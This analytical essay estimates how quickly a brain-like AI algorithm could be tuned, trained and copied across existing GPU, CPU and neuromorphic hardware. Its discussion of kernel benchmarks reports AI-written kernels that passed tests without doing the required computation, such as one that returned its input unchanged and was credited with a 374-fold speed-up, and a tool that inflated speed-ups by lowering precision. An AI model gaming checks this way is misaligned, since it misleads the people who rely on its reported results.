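Changing the number format can take only minutes. Since the A100, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to round 32-bit numbers slightly and process them in the matrix units, and one line of PyTorch code turns this on. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at up to eightfold for matrix multiplications limited by arithmetic speed.

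Smaller number formats take more care. With 8-bit numbers, the third version of FlashAttention sped up from 740 trillion to almost 1,200 trillion FLOP/s, a gain of 1.6 times on a chip that is rated for a gain of 2. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the A100 and older chips can't benefit from this. Small formats could also stop an algorithm from learning. In a common 8-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.01 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. A system that learns through many tiny changes would need to store its weights more precisely, even if it did its multiplications in 8 bits. Researchers can only find out whether an algorithm learns in each format by training it that way, which would take perhaps a month if a run lasted two weeks.

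Splitting one system across chips may require another change to the design. Dao and Gu rearranged the Mamba layer so that several GPUs could share it while stopping to exchange data half as often. They describe existing software, which is optimized for transformers, as a major obstacle to adopting new designs. A lab that already has specialists would probably need one to three months for this work. Engineers can skip it if each copy of the system fits on a single chip, because they can start thousands of copies without connecting them.

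Chip failures matter little on a small cluster but often interrupt a run on a large one. Suppose each chip interrupts a job once every five years. A run on 165 chips would stop about every 11 days, but one on 100,000 chips would stop about every 26 minutes. The larger run has to save its state often, replace broken chips automatically and restart quickly. Large labs already have software for this and could adapt it within days or weeks, but a small group might never have needed it. Independent copies are easier to run here too, because a broken chip stops only the copy running on it.

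### How much AI systems shorten the work

AI systems now do some of this programming, and the best results come from tuning kernels that already exist. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a general coding agent at Nvidia running on Claude Opus 4.6 had seven days to improve attention on the B200. According to the paper, FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's own attention kernel had each taken months of manual work. The agent tried more than 500 ideas, kept 40 successive versions and beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% and Nvidia's kernel by up to 3.5%. The agent then adapted the result to a common variant of attention in about 30 minutes.

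The agent had the source code of FlashAttention-4 to study, so it didn't repeat the original months of work in a week. Its results on other kernels are more useful for judging a new algorithm:

| Kernel | Time given | Gain over the specialists' version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 7 days | up to 10.5% |
| Triangle attention, used to predict protein structures | 7 days | about 5% less running time |
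| GatedDeltaNet | 7 days | up to 4.1 times faster |
| Three kernels for language models | 24 hours each | 1.1 to 1.6 times faster |

The largest gain was on GatedDeltaNet, which is recent and has had much less tuning than attention. A brain-like algorithm would have had even less tuning, so an agent might find large gains quickly.

Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results in May 2026, when they gave seven language models 250 programming problems and kept the fastest correct answer out of five for each. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 96–99% of the problems at each level of difficulty, but its kernels ran on average at 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch. The models could not run their code, measure it and try again, which is how Nvidia's agent made its progress. Together, the two results suggest that an AI system can write a correct kernel almost at once but needs days of trial and error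 to write a fast one.

Reported speed-ups in this field need checking. Under the usual test, kernels written by GPT-5.5 appeared to run 1.43 times faster than PyTorch, but most of the difference arose because the test leaves off PyTorch's one-line setting for 32-bit numbers. Some kernels also passed without doing the required computation. One was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. It passed because the test contained no negative numbers, and it was credited with a speed-up of 374 times.

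A few huge results can also inflate an average. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists a mean speed-up of 10.2 for a tool called KernelBlaster, but its geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, is only 2.6. Another tool, CudaForge, gained part of its speed by calculating less precisely. *CuTeGen* (2026) found that its rival CudaForge had lowered the precision in 24% of the cases where it reported a speed-up.

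Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. If the number of operations stayed the same, a program that became 52 times faster must have started below 2% of the chip's peak speed. Research code for an unfamiliar algorithm could easily start that low, but a tuned program already running at 10% of peak could gain at most tenfold.

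### Would this work for an unfamiliar algorithm?

These tests mostly use operations with plenty of public code, and GatedDeltaNet is the closest to a new algorithm. An agent asked to speed up a cortex-like learner would have few similar kernels to copy from. It could still read the chip's documentation, check its results against a slow but correct program, and time every attempt. Nvidia's agent relied heavily on this kind of feedback, so the lack of examples might add days or weeks to the work without making it impossible.

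Changing the mathematics is harder to automate. The agent can check a new kernel in seconds by comparing its output with the slow program's. But Mamba-2's outputs were designed to differ from Mamba's, so the only way to find out whether it still learned well was to train it. If each test takes two weeks on 165 chips, an agent can't try 500 ideas in a week unless small, short runs predict the result. Cheating is also harder to catch when nobody knows how the algorithm should behave. A kernel that skips a rare but important learning step might pass every test but produce a system that later stops improving.

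AI systems can also help find the cause of failures. Anthropic describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Such help would let a small group run a large cluster sooner, though the group would still need people who could judge whether a fix was right.

### Moving to other chips

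Kernels often have to change even between Nvidia's own chips. FlashAttention-3 didn't run on the B200 when that chip arrived. PyTorch's developers explain that Nvidia had replaced the matrix instructions FlashAttention-3 used with new ones that keep their data in a different memory. *MpFA* (2026) adds that attention kernels for the RTX 5090, a gaming card of the same Blackwell generation, can't make full use of the data-centre chips. A small group that tuned its program on gaming cards would therefore have to redo part of the work after renting a cluster.

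Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own instructions and their own compilers, which translate programs into those instructions. If a program uses only standard operations, the compiler can do most of the translation, and a slow version might run within days. Engineers have to rewrite any kernels they wrote by hand for Nvidia chips. Companies rarely publish how long this takes, but one to three months for a fast version seems plausible. AI agents may help less than they do with Nvidia chips, because there is less public code for TPUs and Trainium to learn from.

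Some algorithms lose more speed than others when moved to a different chip. SpikingBrain, which is mostly matrix multiplication, ran almost as efficiently on a Chinese GPU as on an Nvidia one, but the irregular graph network's utilization fell by almost half on a TPU.

A program written for Nvidia chips can't use the other chips in the fleet until engineers finish versions for them. Google's researchers would probably write for TPUs first and for Nvidia chips later. A lab that already runs its models on several kinds of chips, as Anthropic does, has engineers who could work on all the versions at once.

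### Before the discovery or after it?

Byrnes expects researchers to optimize the code early, before the algorithm attracts attention, because this saves them training time. He is clearly right about year-long runs. If optimizing the code makes a twelve-month run ten times faster, the researchers finish sooner even if the optimization takes ten months.

The incentive to optimize weakens as runs get shorter. Doubling the speed of a two-week run saves one week. Researchers who planned dozens of runs might still do the work, but many would rather spend the time improving the algorithm. A small group whose run took two weeks on 165 H100s at 10% utilization might well stop optimizing there and leave a further two- to fourfold speedup for later.

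A shortage of specialists is one reason to expect the work to start only after the discovery. Tri Dao, for example, is an author of all four FlashAttention papers and both Mamba papers. If so few people do this work at the highest level, an obscure research program may not attract any of them. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, since Nvidia's agent did expert-level tuning without any modification for the task. Mamba also counts against it, because two researchers wrote a fast kernel for their own method before anyone else had a reason to.

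A large lab could have more tuning left to do after the discovery than a small group would. The same two-week run at 0.1% utilization would need 16,500 H100s, or about 2% of what OpenAI probably had for research at the end of 2025. A lab that can spare that many chips may find the algorithm with untuned code. Byrnes's reasoning applies to researchers who are short of chips, and he expects that kind of group to make the discovery.

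If he is right, the program already runs reasonably well on the day of the discovery. Starting thousands of independent copies might then take days, and preparing a much larger training run might take a few weeks. If the tuning starts only after the discovery, specialists working by hand would probably need six to twelve months to get most of the available speed. With agents like Nvidia's, one to three months seems more likely, as long as somebody has found a version of the mathematics that suits the matrix units. Without such a version, nobody can say how long the tuning would take.

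Engineers would do much of this work during the one to three months that a lab might need to redirect its chips. The lab could run the slow version on the first chips it freed and install faster kernels as engineers finished them. Even at 1% utilization, an algorithm with a thousandfold efficiency gain would do 25 times as much on each chip as a language model at 40% utilization.

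## What the installed fleet would deliver in the first days

If one organization controlled all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, it could run 16 million copies of a brain-like system that needed one H100-equivalent per copy, or about 12,800 copies if each needed 1,250. The fleet has roughly doubled since then, but that affects the number of copies far less than the 1,250-fold difference in what each copy might need.

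No discoverer would get the whole fleet, so the table also shows results for different numbers of obtainable chips. Each copy needs enough chips to hold its memory and enough to do its arithmetic, so the number it needs is the larger of the two. At Byrnes's bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a copy's arithmetic requires ten H100s at 1% utilization, one at 10%, and a quarter of one at 40%.

| | Low | Middle | High | Copies if only this factor leaves its middle value |
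|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents obtainable | 5,000 | 870,000 | 16 million | 380 to 1.2 million |
| Utilization | 1% | 10% | 40% | 67,000 in every case |
| Chips needed to hold one copy | 1,250 | 13 | 1 | 700 to 870,000 |
| Copies, all three factors together | 4 | 67,000 | 16 million | |

A cloud customer could rent 5,000 chips within days or weeks, and a research director at a large lab could reassign about that many within a week. The middle figure is half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, the share that probably went to research. A lab would take one to three months to redirect that much. The high figure is an upper limit for the whole world.

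The number of chips obtainable affects the result most, by a factor of 3,200, followed by memory per copy. Utilization makes no difference in this range, because a copy that needs 13 chips for memory gets more arithmetic from them than it needs, even at 1% utilization. It starts to matter below about 0.8%. At 0.3%, the limit for copies that use each weight once, a copy would need 33 chips, and the middle case would fall to 26,000 copies. Utilization always matters for training, which depends on the total number of operations.

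The low values are unlikely to occur together. Anyone who had trained a system that needed 1,250 chips per copy would own or rent far more than 5,000 chips. A small group that made the discovery on 165 chips would have a system that needed at most 165 per copy, so its 5,000 rented chips would run between 30 and 5,000 copies.

### Counting memory instead of arithmetic

These numbers assume every H100-equivalent has an H100's 80 GB of memory. But the unit measures arithmetic speed, and newer chips don't always increase memory and speed by the same proportion. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) also counts chips in H100-equivalents, but he uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI systems they can run.

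The correction is small for Blackwell chips, because a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and has roughly 190 GB of memory, or 76 GB per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 GB, so a fleet of H200s could hold three-quarters more copies than the table shows. Google's Trillium chip has 32 GB and counts as a little under one H100, so a fleet of them could hold fewer than half as many copies as the table shows.

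The next generation will probably have less memory relative to its speed. Dean projected that Nvidia's Rubin would reach six times the H100's arithmetic speed, and Nvidia has announced 288 GB of memory for it, which gives 48 GB per H100-equivalent. A copy with 100 TB of weights would take about 2,080 H100-equivalents instead of 1,250, although it would occupy only about 350 physical chips. As Rubin chips join the fleet, the count of H100-equivalents will rise faster than the number of such copies the fleet can hold.

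### How other estimates compare

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that current models can do. It assumes OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models in 2025, and that these produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

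The result depends heavily on how many tokens equal a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would be a day's work for 80 million people. Epoch also used tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On tasks that take a programmer an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

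Epoch's third method divided the available operations by the brain's supposed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and gave only about 100,000 copies. Part of the gap from the token method's result comes from working hours, since these copies run all day and each does the work of three eight-hour shifts. Even after adjusting for that, the token method gives about 20 times as many workers. At Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the third method would give over a million copies.

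Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 does an hour of expert work, again only on tasks that models can already solve. Dean's forecast is for the end of 2027 and assumes much better algorithms. He expects a leading company to run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. Dividing each estimate by its chips puts them on one scale:

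| Estimate | Human-speed workers active at any moment, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Dean, for late 2027 | about 50 |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | about 5 |
| Milkweed | 2 |
| Epoch AI, from the brain's FLOP/s | about 0.2 |
| Brain-like copy that fits on one chip | 1 |
| Brain-like copy with 100 TB of its own weights | 0.0008 |

The estimates based on language models are high partly because many users share one set of weights, so a figure of five workers per chip doesn't apply to copies that learn separately. Byrnes expects hundreds of millions of copies, which would require about ten copies per chip on today's fleet, or one per chip on a fleet ten times as large.

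Estimates of the number of AI workers depend as much on definitions as on hardware. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the worldwide total at 6.8 million, slightly fewer than Epoch estimates for OpenAI alone. One of the post's methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI services, so that method measures current demand more than the chips' capacity. The post also assigns each worker 57.6 million tokens a month, about 12 times as many per working hour as Epoch's estimate, which is based on human thinking speed.

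A common argument for large numbers of copies fails for a brain-like system because it assumes that training takes vastly more computing power than running. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes this argument, estimating that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes it too in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he expects that a lab could use its training resources to run millions of copies.

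If a system needs only as much computation to learn as a human brain performs in a lifetime, the same amount of computation will run one copy for a lifetime, or about 30 copies for a year. Byrnes's lower estimate for training, 2 × 10²² operations, would be enough to run six copies for a year. So in his scenario, a large population of copies has to run on chips that other people installed for other purposes.

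### Training a system in three hours

A brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second does 6 × 10²² in 20 years and 9.5 × 10²² in 30. Rounding up to 10²³ gives five times Byrnes's estimate for training. On 100,000 H100s at 10% utilization, the time would be:

10²³ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 10%) = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

The same job would take 70 days on 165 H100s and about a minute on the whole fleet of 16 million. The one-minute figure is unrealistic because the calculation assumes that engineers can divide 20 years of learning into any number of pieces and run them all at once. Some learning depends on earlier learning, as when a child learns to count before learning to multiply.

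If the learning can't be divided, the only way to shorten it is to run a single learner faster. Fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks requires a speed-up of about 520 times, and fitting it into 2.8 hours requires about 63,000 times. Byrnes, who expects training to take a couple of weeks, assumes a speed-up of 100 times or more from faster steps, parallel learning and removing human inefficiencies. At exactly 100 times, 20 years would still take about ten weeks. But he also doubts that a learner needs 20 years, because the cleverest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults.

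### How fast one copy could learn

Byrnes explains why he expects a large speed-up in an older post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, trained for 14 days and used 10²³ operations. Byrnes assumes in the post that 30 years of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which at AlphaStar's rate would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than a human. He notes that this works only if the new algorithm can be split into parallel work as well as AlphaStar's training was. AlphaStar learned from many games played at the same time, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a single learner could go.

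His other argument is that chips are about 10 million times faster than neurons, so even if programmers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, a factor of 100 would remain. But that compares one circuit with one neuron. The brain's synapses all work at once, whereas a GPU has far fewer arithmetic units and must reuse them for one operation after another. An H100 at 10% utilization only equals Byrnes's bound for the brain in total operations, so a faster copy needs more chips.

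Jacob Cannell thinks one brain-sized network needs the memory and bandwidth of roughly 1,000 GPUs to run at human speed. Those GPUs would have spare arithmetic capacity, so they could run about 1,000 copies of the network from the same weights. By his estimate, a million GPUs would run a million copies, but each would still think at human speed.

Memory bandwidth alone doesn't force that conclusion, because a developer could spread one network over ten times as many chips, and each would then read a tenth as much at every step. But the chips would have to exchange their results more often. Suppose the algorithm takes 100 successive steps for each second of human thought. At 520 times human speed, each step has to finish in 19 microseconds. If the program reads 100 GB of weights at every step, it needs the bandwidth of about 1,600 H100s, which must also exchange results within those 19 microseconds.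 Starting a kernel and sending a message between chips each take some microseconds, so each step has time for only a few exchanges.

Figures in Byrnes's post allow a rough check of whether the links between chips would be fast enough. He imagines dividing a brain into 400 cubes, each about 13.5 millimetres on a side, with one chip per cube. Most nerve fibres are short enough to stay inside one cube, so only 8 to 160 billion signals a second would have to cross between chips. If each chip has a link of 50 billion bytes per second and each signal takes eight bytes, the links could carry this traffic at 16 to 310 times human speed. Links inside a modern rack are up to 18 times faster, and an algorithm that didn't imitate individual neurons would send less data. But this estimate leaves out the delay of each message, which is often the harder limit.

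A compact system therefore looks able to run at tens of times human speed, and might reach a few hundred times. Cannell is probably right that GPUs would run a system with 100 TB of weights, spread across 1,250 or more chips, at not much more than human speed. Amodei expects future models to work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Merging what parallel copies learn

Cannell thinks 1,000 copies learning side by side are almost as good as one copy learning 1,000 times faster, and estimates that either way a lifetime of training would take about a month rather than decades. Byrnes's estimate is similar, but Cannell's depends entirely on merging what the copies have learned.

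To illustrate the problem, Byrnes imagines ten identical copies of a system at the level of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Could a developer then combine them into one system that had learned all ten things as well as if it had done them one after another?

The simplest method starts every copy from the same weights W and adds up the changes:

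new weights = W + (change in copy 1 + change in copy 2 + ... + change in copy n)

If two copies have changed the same weight for different reasons, adding their changes together may spoil what both learned. If all the copies have learned the same thing, adding their changes overshoots. Averaging prevents the overshoot, but it shrinks a lesson that only one copy in 1,000 learned to a thousandth of its strength. Developers of neural networks avoid most of these problems by merging very small changes very often. A brain-like algorithm would need changes that combine in the same way, or records of experience that one central learner could study afterwards.

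Brains offer little evidence about whether this is possible, because animals have no way to merge their brains and thus no reason to evolve an algorithm that allows it. Experience with neural networks is more encouraging. An image-recognition network that normally takes 117,000 small steps to train can also learn in 3,000 larger ones, each based on the entire training set. Each larger step is easy to divide among many chips, but the 3,000 steps still have to happen in order.

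Moving the data is the easier part. A chip takes 1.6 seconds to send 80 GB over a link of 50 GB per second, and combining all the copies' changes takes roughly twice that. Copies running at human speed and merging every ten minutes would spend about half a percent of their time merging. At 50 times human speed, ten minutes of experience would take 12 seconds, and merging would add about a quarter to the running time.

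Even with perfect merging, some lessons depend on earlier ones. Byrnes gives the example of mathematics, where a student needs multiplication before exponents, and exponents long before the more abstract branches. He is cautiously optimistic that copies could learn unrelated subjects in parallel but doesn't know how much time this would save. The relation is:

training time = (experience that must come in order + remaining experience / number of copies) / speed of each copy

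For 20 years of experience and 1,000 copies, it gives these times:

| Share that must come in order | At human speed | At 50 times human speed | At 500 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1% | 80 days | 1.6 days | 4 hours |
| 10% | 2 years | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| All | 20 years | 146 days | 15 days |

It is therefore reasonable to expect the run to take two weeks if a tenth of the learning must come in order and each copy runs 50 times faster than a person. With 100 copies it would take 16 days instead of 15, and with a million it would take only a few hours less than 15 days. A developer with 5,000 chips could run 100 copies, assuming one chip for each human-speed equivalent, and would gain almost nothing on this run from the rest of the fleet.

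Learners that run faster than humans also need experience supplied faster. A thousand copies at 50 times human speed take in 50,000 hours of experience every hour, and merging them adds nothing unless each copy's experience is different. Byrnes expects nearly all of it to come from videos, books and virtual worlds, with a little real-world practice at the end. Developers can speed up everything but the real-world practice. If he is wrong, and a learner must spend 20,000 hours in sequence handling objects with a robot and talking to people, training will take at least 2.3 years no matter how many chips are available.

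### What to do with the remaining chips

A single training run can use only so many chips, so a discoverer with hundreds of thousands would have to choose among other uses for the rest. The easiest to arrange is running more copies. The middle case has 67,000 copies working around the clock, while Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI labs at around 10,000. But somebody would have to divide the work among the copies and check the results. If each copy wrote one report a day and a person could check 20, the lab would need over 3,000 reviewers. The copies could check each other, but copies of one system tend to miss the same mistakes. One critic of Karnofsky's essay doubts that anyone knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within about a year. These problems would matter least for separate jobs with results that are easy to verify, such as proving theorems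 or speeding up kernels.

Making each copy faster avoids the need to coordinate many copies, but Amodei warns that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit fast systems. Suppose a researcher spends half her time thinking and half waiting for experiments. A copy that thinks 50 times faster would finish the same project only about twice as fast. If waiting took up a fifth of her time, the copy would finish 4.6 times as fast. Biology and robotics would benefit less than mathematics, and AI research would fall in between because its experiments are programs that also need chips.

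In the interview *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman, a researcher, points out that extra computing power can be used to train larger AIs as well as to run more of the existing ones. If a system needed 100 times as many operations per second as Byrnes's bound, training it on 20 years of experience would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. With the work divided perfectly among them, 100,000 H100s at 10% utilization could do that in a week. Training would take longer if some lessons had to come in order, and a larger network might also run more slowly.

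Nobody would know beforehand how much better a larger system would perform. LLM developers predict the gain from trends across many earlier models, but the discoverer of a new algorithm might have trained it at only one size. Settings that worked in the small system could also fail in the large one, and engineers might not notice until well into the run. They would probably train several intermediate sizes first, which takes more time but few chips.

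The remaining use for the fleet is trying variations of the algorithm. Epoch AI says a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The 870,000 chips in the middle case could support more than 5,000 simultaneous two-week runs of the new algorithm, each using 165 chips. Byrnes thinks one or two full-length runs might be enough if researchers also did many smaller studies, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

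Parallel experiments are most useful when researchers already know what they want to vary. They help less with a fault that nobody understands, because each test depends on the result of the last. Ten successive rounds of two-week runs take 20 weeks even if each round includes 5,000 runs. Dean still expects experiments to use a lot of computing power. In his forecast for 2027, a leading company uses 35% of its computing power for experiments and 20% for generating training data, compared with about 6% for running the AIs that do the research.

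### How far "instant" and "enormous" hold

"Instant" is accurate for starting more copies of a finished system on chips that the discoverer already controls. Each chip can receive its share of the weights over a fast link in seconds, and even slow storage and ordinary mishaps would add only hours. If each copy fitted on one or two chips, a lab could plausibly go from one copy to several thousand on the day its managers approved it.

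Training would not be instant. A full-length run would probably take a few weeks for a compact system whose copies can merge what they learn, and several months or years if they can't. The first version would also be less efficient than the improved one that Byrnes fits on a gaming GPU in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. In his older post, he guessed that going from rough research code to polished software for large-scale training would take three to six years, based on how long deep learning took in the 2010s. AI systems that write kernels have since made that guess look too long, but they don't shorten the training runs needed to test each change.

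Whether the result is "enormous" depends on the comparison. If the whole fleet ran one copy per chip around the clock, its 16 million copies would work as many hours as 48 million people, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. More plausibly, a lab or well-funded customer with 5,000 chips would run between 380 and 5,000 copies in the first week, which could work as many hours as 1,100 to 15,000 people. That would have almost no effect on the world economy, but if the copies were as capable as good researchers, it could match the staff of all the leading AI labs combined.

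## What changes if the algorithm needs new hardware

A lab with 5,000 GPUs can run hundreds or thousands of copies only if GPUs suit the algorithm reasonably well. Some researchers who build brain-like systems think GPUs are the wrong hardware for them. If they are right, the discoverer might have a working algorithm but no good way to run it on the millions of GPUs already installed, and would have to wait for someone to design and manufacture better chips.

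### When existing chips stop being worthwhile

By the gain formula, a new algorithm beats the old one on the same chips as long as its efficiency gain times the ratio of new to old utilization is more than 1. The break-even point is therefore:

break-even utilization = old utilization / efficiency gain

| Efficiency gain | Break-even if the old algorithm runs at 40% | Break-even if it runs at 20% |
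|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.002% |

With Byrnes's thousandfold gain, even a program that uses each weight only once stays well above break-even. But the GPU simulation of a piece of cortex, at 0.002%, would need a 20,000-fold gain to break even. An algorithm needs new hardware if it falls below break-even on every kind of chip people already own.

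The test assumes that the old algorithm can do the same job. Byrnes doubts that LLMs ever will, and if he is right, the new algorithm has no rival to be compared with and only its price matters. If a copy of it did the work of a brilliant scientist for $500 an hour on GPUs that it used inefficiently, people would pay for it, even if a better chip could one day do the same work for $5.

An algorithm could also be unusable on existing chips at any price, because it doesn't fit in memory or runs too slowly. Memory is rarely an absolute barrier for someone with a large cluster, since 1,250 H100s can hold 100 TB. Speed can be an absolute barrier, because extra chips don't shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order. Suppose an algorithm took a million successive steps for each second of human thought, and a GPU cluster needed 10 microseconds per step. Each copy would think ten times more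 slowly than a person, which might be tolerable for doing mathematics but not for controlling a robot. A cortex-like algorithm probably needs far fewer steps, since neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second.

### The case for a different kind of chip

The Thousand Brains Project, which builds AI based on Jeff Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, avoids GPUs for now. Its program, Monty, consists of many *learning modules* based on columns of the cortex. Each module receives input from its own patch of a sensor and learns its own models of objects. The modules then vote on what they are sensing.

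In *David Eagleman Podcast with Jeff Hawkins*, a thread on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, one participant explains that GPUs are suited to applying one set of weights to many inputs, while the project's system, Monty, has many sets of weights with one input for each. Viviane Clay, who works on the project, replies that a brain-like system uses only a tiny part of its weights for any given input. The group runs Monty on CPUs, which are more flexible, and is looking for partners who design chips for brain-like programs.

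Such a chip could exploit three features of the brain. If few connections are active at a time, the chip can skip the inactive ones instead of multiplying zeros. If neurons respond only when a signal arrives, each part of the chip can run when its own signals arrive, without waiting to collect a batch. If each small processor has its own memory beside it, the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from main memory.

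A very efficient algorithm would not necessarily need such a chip, because the more efficient an algorithm is, the less it matters that the hardware suits it badly. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learned to recognize objects with far fewer operations than deep learning. The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert*, which announced the paper, claims an advantage of eight orders of magnitude over vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network. With a gain that large, break-even utilization would be 0.0000004%, so GPUs would be worth using even if they ran the algorithm extremely inefficiently. However, the claim is the group's own, and recognizing objects is far from general intelligence.

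In the Thousand Brains Project's *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026), Xavier, a master's student at ETH Zurich, describes a system that adds more detailed cortical processing to Monty's design. He compared CPUs, GPUs and *processing-in-memory* chips, which put small processors inside the memory. He had expected these systems to need very particular hardware, but he concluded that CPUs were "more than good enough" for the short to medium term. He still thinks special chips will matter later. He doesn't rule out GPUs, and the project's *Add GPU Support for Monty* lists GPU acceleration for some of the computations as work for contributors.

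### CPUs as a second installed fleet

Xavier estimates that one CPU server can run 400 learning modules, about the size of a guinea pig's cortex, and possibly 2,500, about the size of a cat's. A human cortex would have about 200,000 modules and take up roughly 600 TB, so it would need between 80 and 500 servers, a cluster that many companies and universities could afford.

GPU data centres also contain CPUs. Nvidia's standard H100 server has eight GPUs, two CPUs and 2 TB of ordinary memory, so 300 of them could hold a human-sized system without using the GPUs. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips by October 2025. If all of them were in such servers, there would be 500,000 servers, enough to hold about 1,700 of these systems. There are probably also tens of millions of ordinary servers running the world's websites and databases, which would add far more capacity.

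Running these systems is harder than storing them. The two CPUs in an H100 server can read roughly 0.6 trillion bytes per second from memory, less than a fifth of what a single H100 can. Reading all 2 TB once would take them more than three seconds. If only 1% of the modules were active at each step, reading those would take about 33 milliseconds, which might be fast enough for human speed.

Rich Morin, a forum member, thinks most cortical columns are idle most of the time. He suggests keeping up to 90% of the modules out of memory and loading each one when a message arrives for it. Xavier agrees that sparse activity suits CPUs, but points out that they still have to fetch the active modules' data from main memory. Morin's idea would also help GPUs. With 90% of the modules out of memory, the remaining 60 TB would fit on 750 H100s instead of the 7,500 needed for all 600 TB.

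Commercial evidence that CPUs can beat GPUs is weaker than it looks. Intel's *Numenta Delivers Powerful Inference Performance* claims that a language model optimized by Numenta, Hawkins's company, ran up to 35 times faster on two server CPUs than the standard version on an A100. Only the CPUs ran the optimized model, and their advantage fell to 9 times when the GPU processed eight inputs together. A GPU processing hundreds of inputs together would probably be faster than the CPUs.

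### The brain-inspired machines that exist

*Neuromorphic* chips imitate networks of spiking neurons in hardware. The largest machines built from them are small compared with the human brain's 86 billion neurons:

| Machine | Year | Neurons | Share of a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | 2025 | up to 5 billion | 6% |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang University | 2025 | over 2 billion | about 2.5% |
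| Hala Point, Intel | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 1.3% |
| SpiNNaker2 system for THOR, United States | 2025 | 393 million | 0.5% |

Together they have about a tenth as many neurons as one person. Even the THOR system was among the four largest in the world, according to its supplier, SpiNNcloud (2025). So whoever discovers the algorithm would have no neuromorphic fleet to take over.

The designs differ in how closely they are tied to one kind of algorithm. SpiNNaker2 chips have small general-purpose processor cores. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes a machine with 35,000 of these chips and over five million cores, and NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025) reports that it can simulate 5 billion neurons in real time. BrainScaleS-2 is tied more closely to one kind of algorithm,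 and EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2* (2026) describes a system that will have only 12,000 neurons when fully equipped.

Hala Point is the best example of what such hardware gains and loses. According to Intel (2024), it has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power draw of 2,600 watts. Its memory bandwidth is 16 quadrillion bytes per second, about the same as 4,800 H100s combined. It can process 380 trillion synapse operations per second, whereas an H100 delivering spikes one by one would be limited by its memory bandwidth to about 0.48 trillion additions per second. Hala Point, which is the size of a microwave oven, could therefore replace about 800 H100s for that kind of program.

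But at one byte per synapse, Hala Point stores only 128 GB, less than two H100s. Holding the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would contain 900,000 chips and draw 2 megawatts. The same synapses would fit on 1,250 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 1 megawatt at Colossus 2's power per chip. Today's neuromorphic chips therefore wouldn't let a data centre hold more brain-sized systems, though they might run each one faster. Intel says Hala Point runs its full network 20 times faster than a brain. Nobody knows whether 780 of them could maintain that speed together, since even inside one machine the links between chips carry only about 1/700 as much data as the links between cores.

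Wafer-scale chips relieve the same memory bottleneck without imitating neurons. Cerebras makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on the chip. Its newest system, the CS-4, has three of these processors, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. AI Infra Summit (2026) lists the system's speed as 750 quadrillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 129.6 quadrillion bytes per second. If these figures are accurate, a program needs about 6 operations per byte to reach the corner of the CS-4's roofline, compared with 295 for an H100. A program that used each two-byte weight once could reach 17% of the CS-4's rated speed, compared with 0.3% of the H100's.

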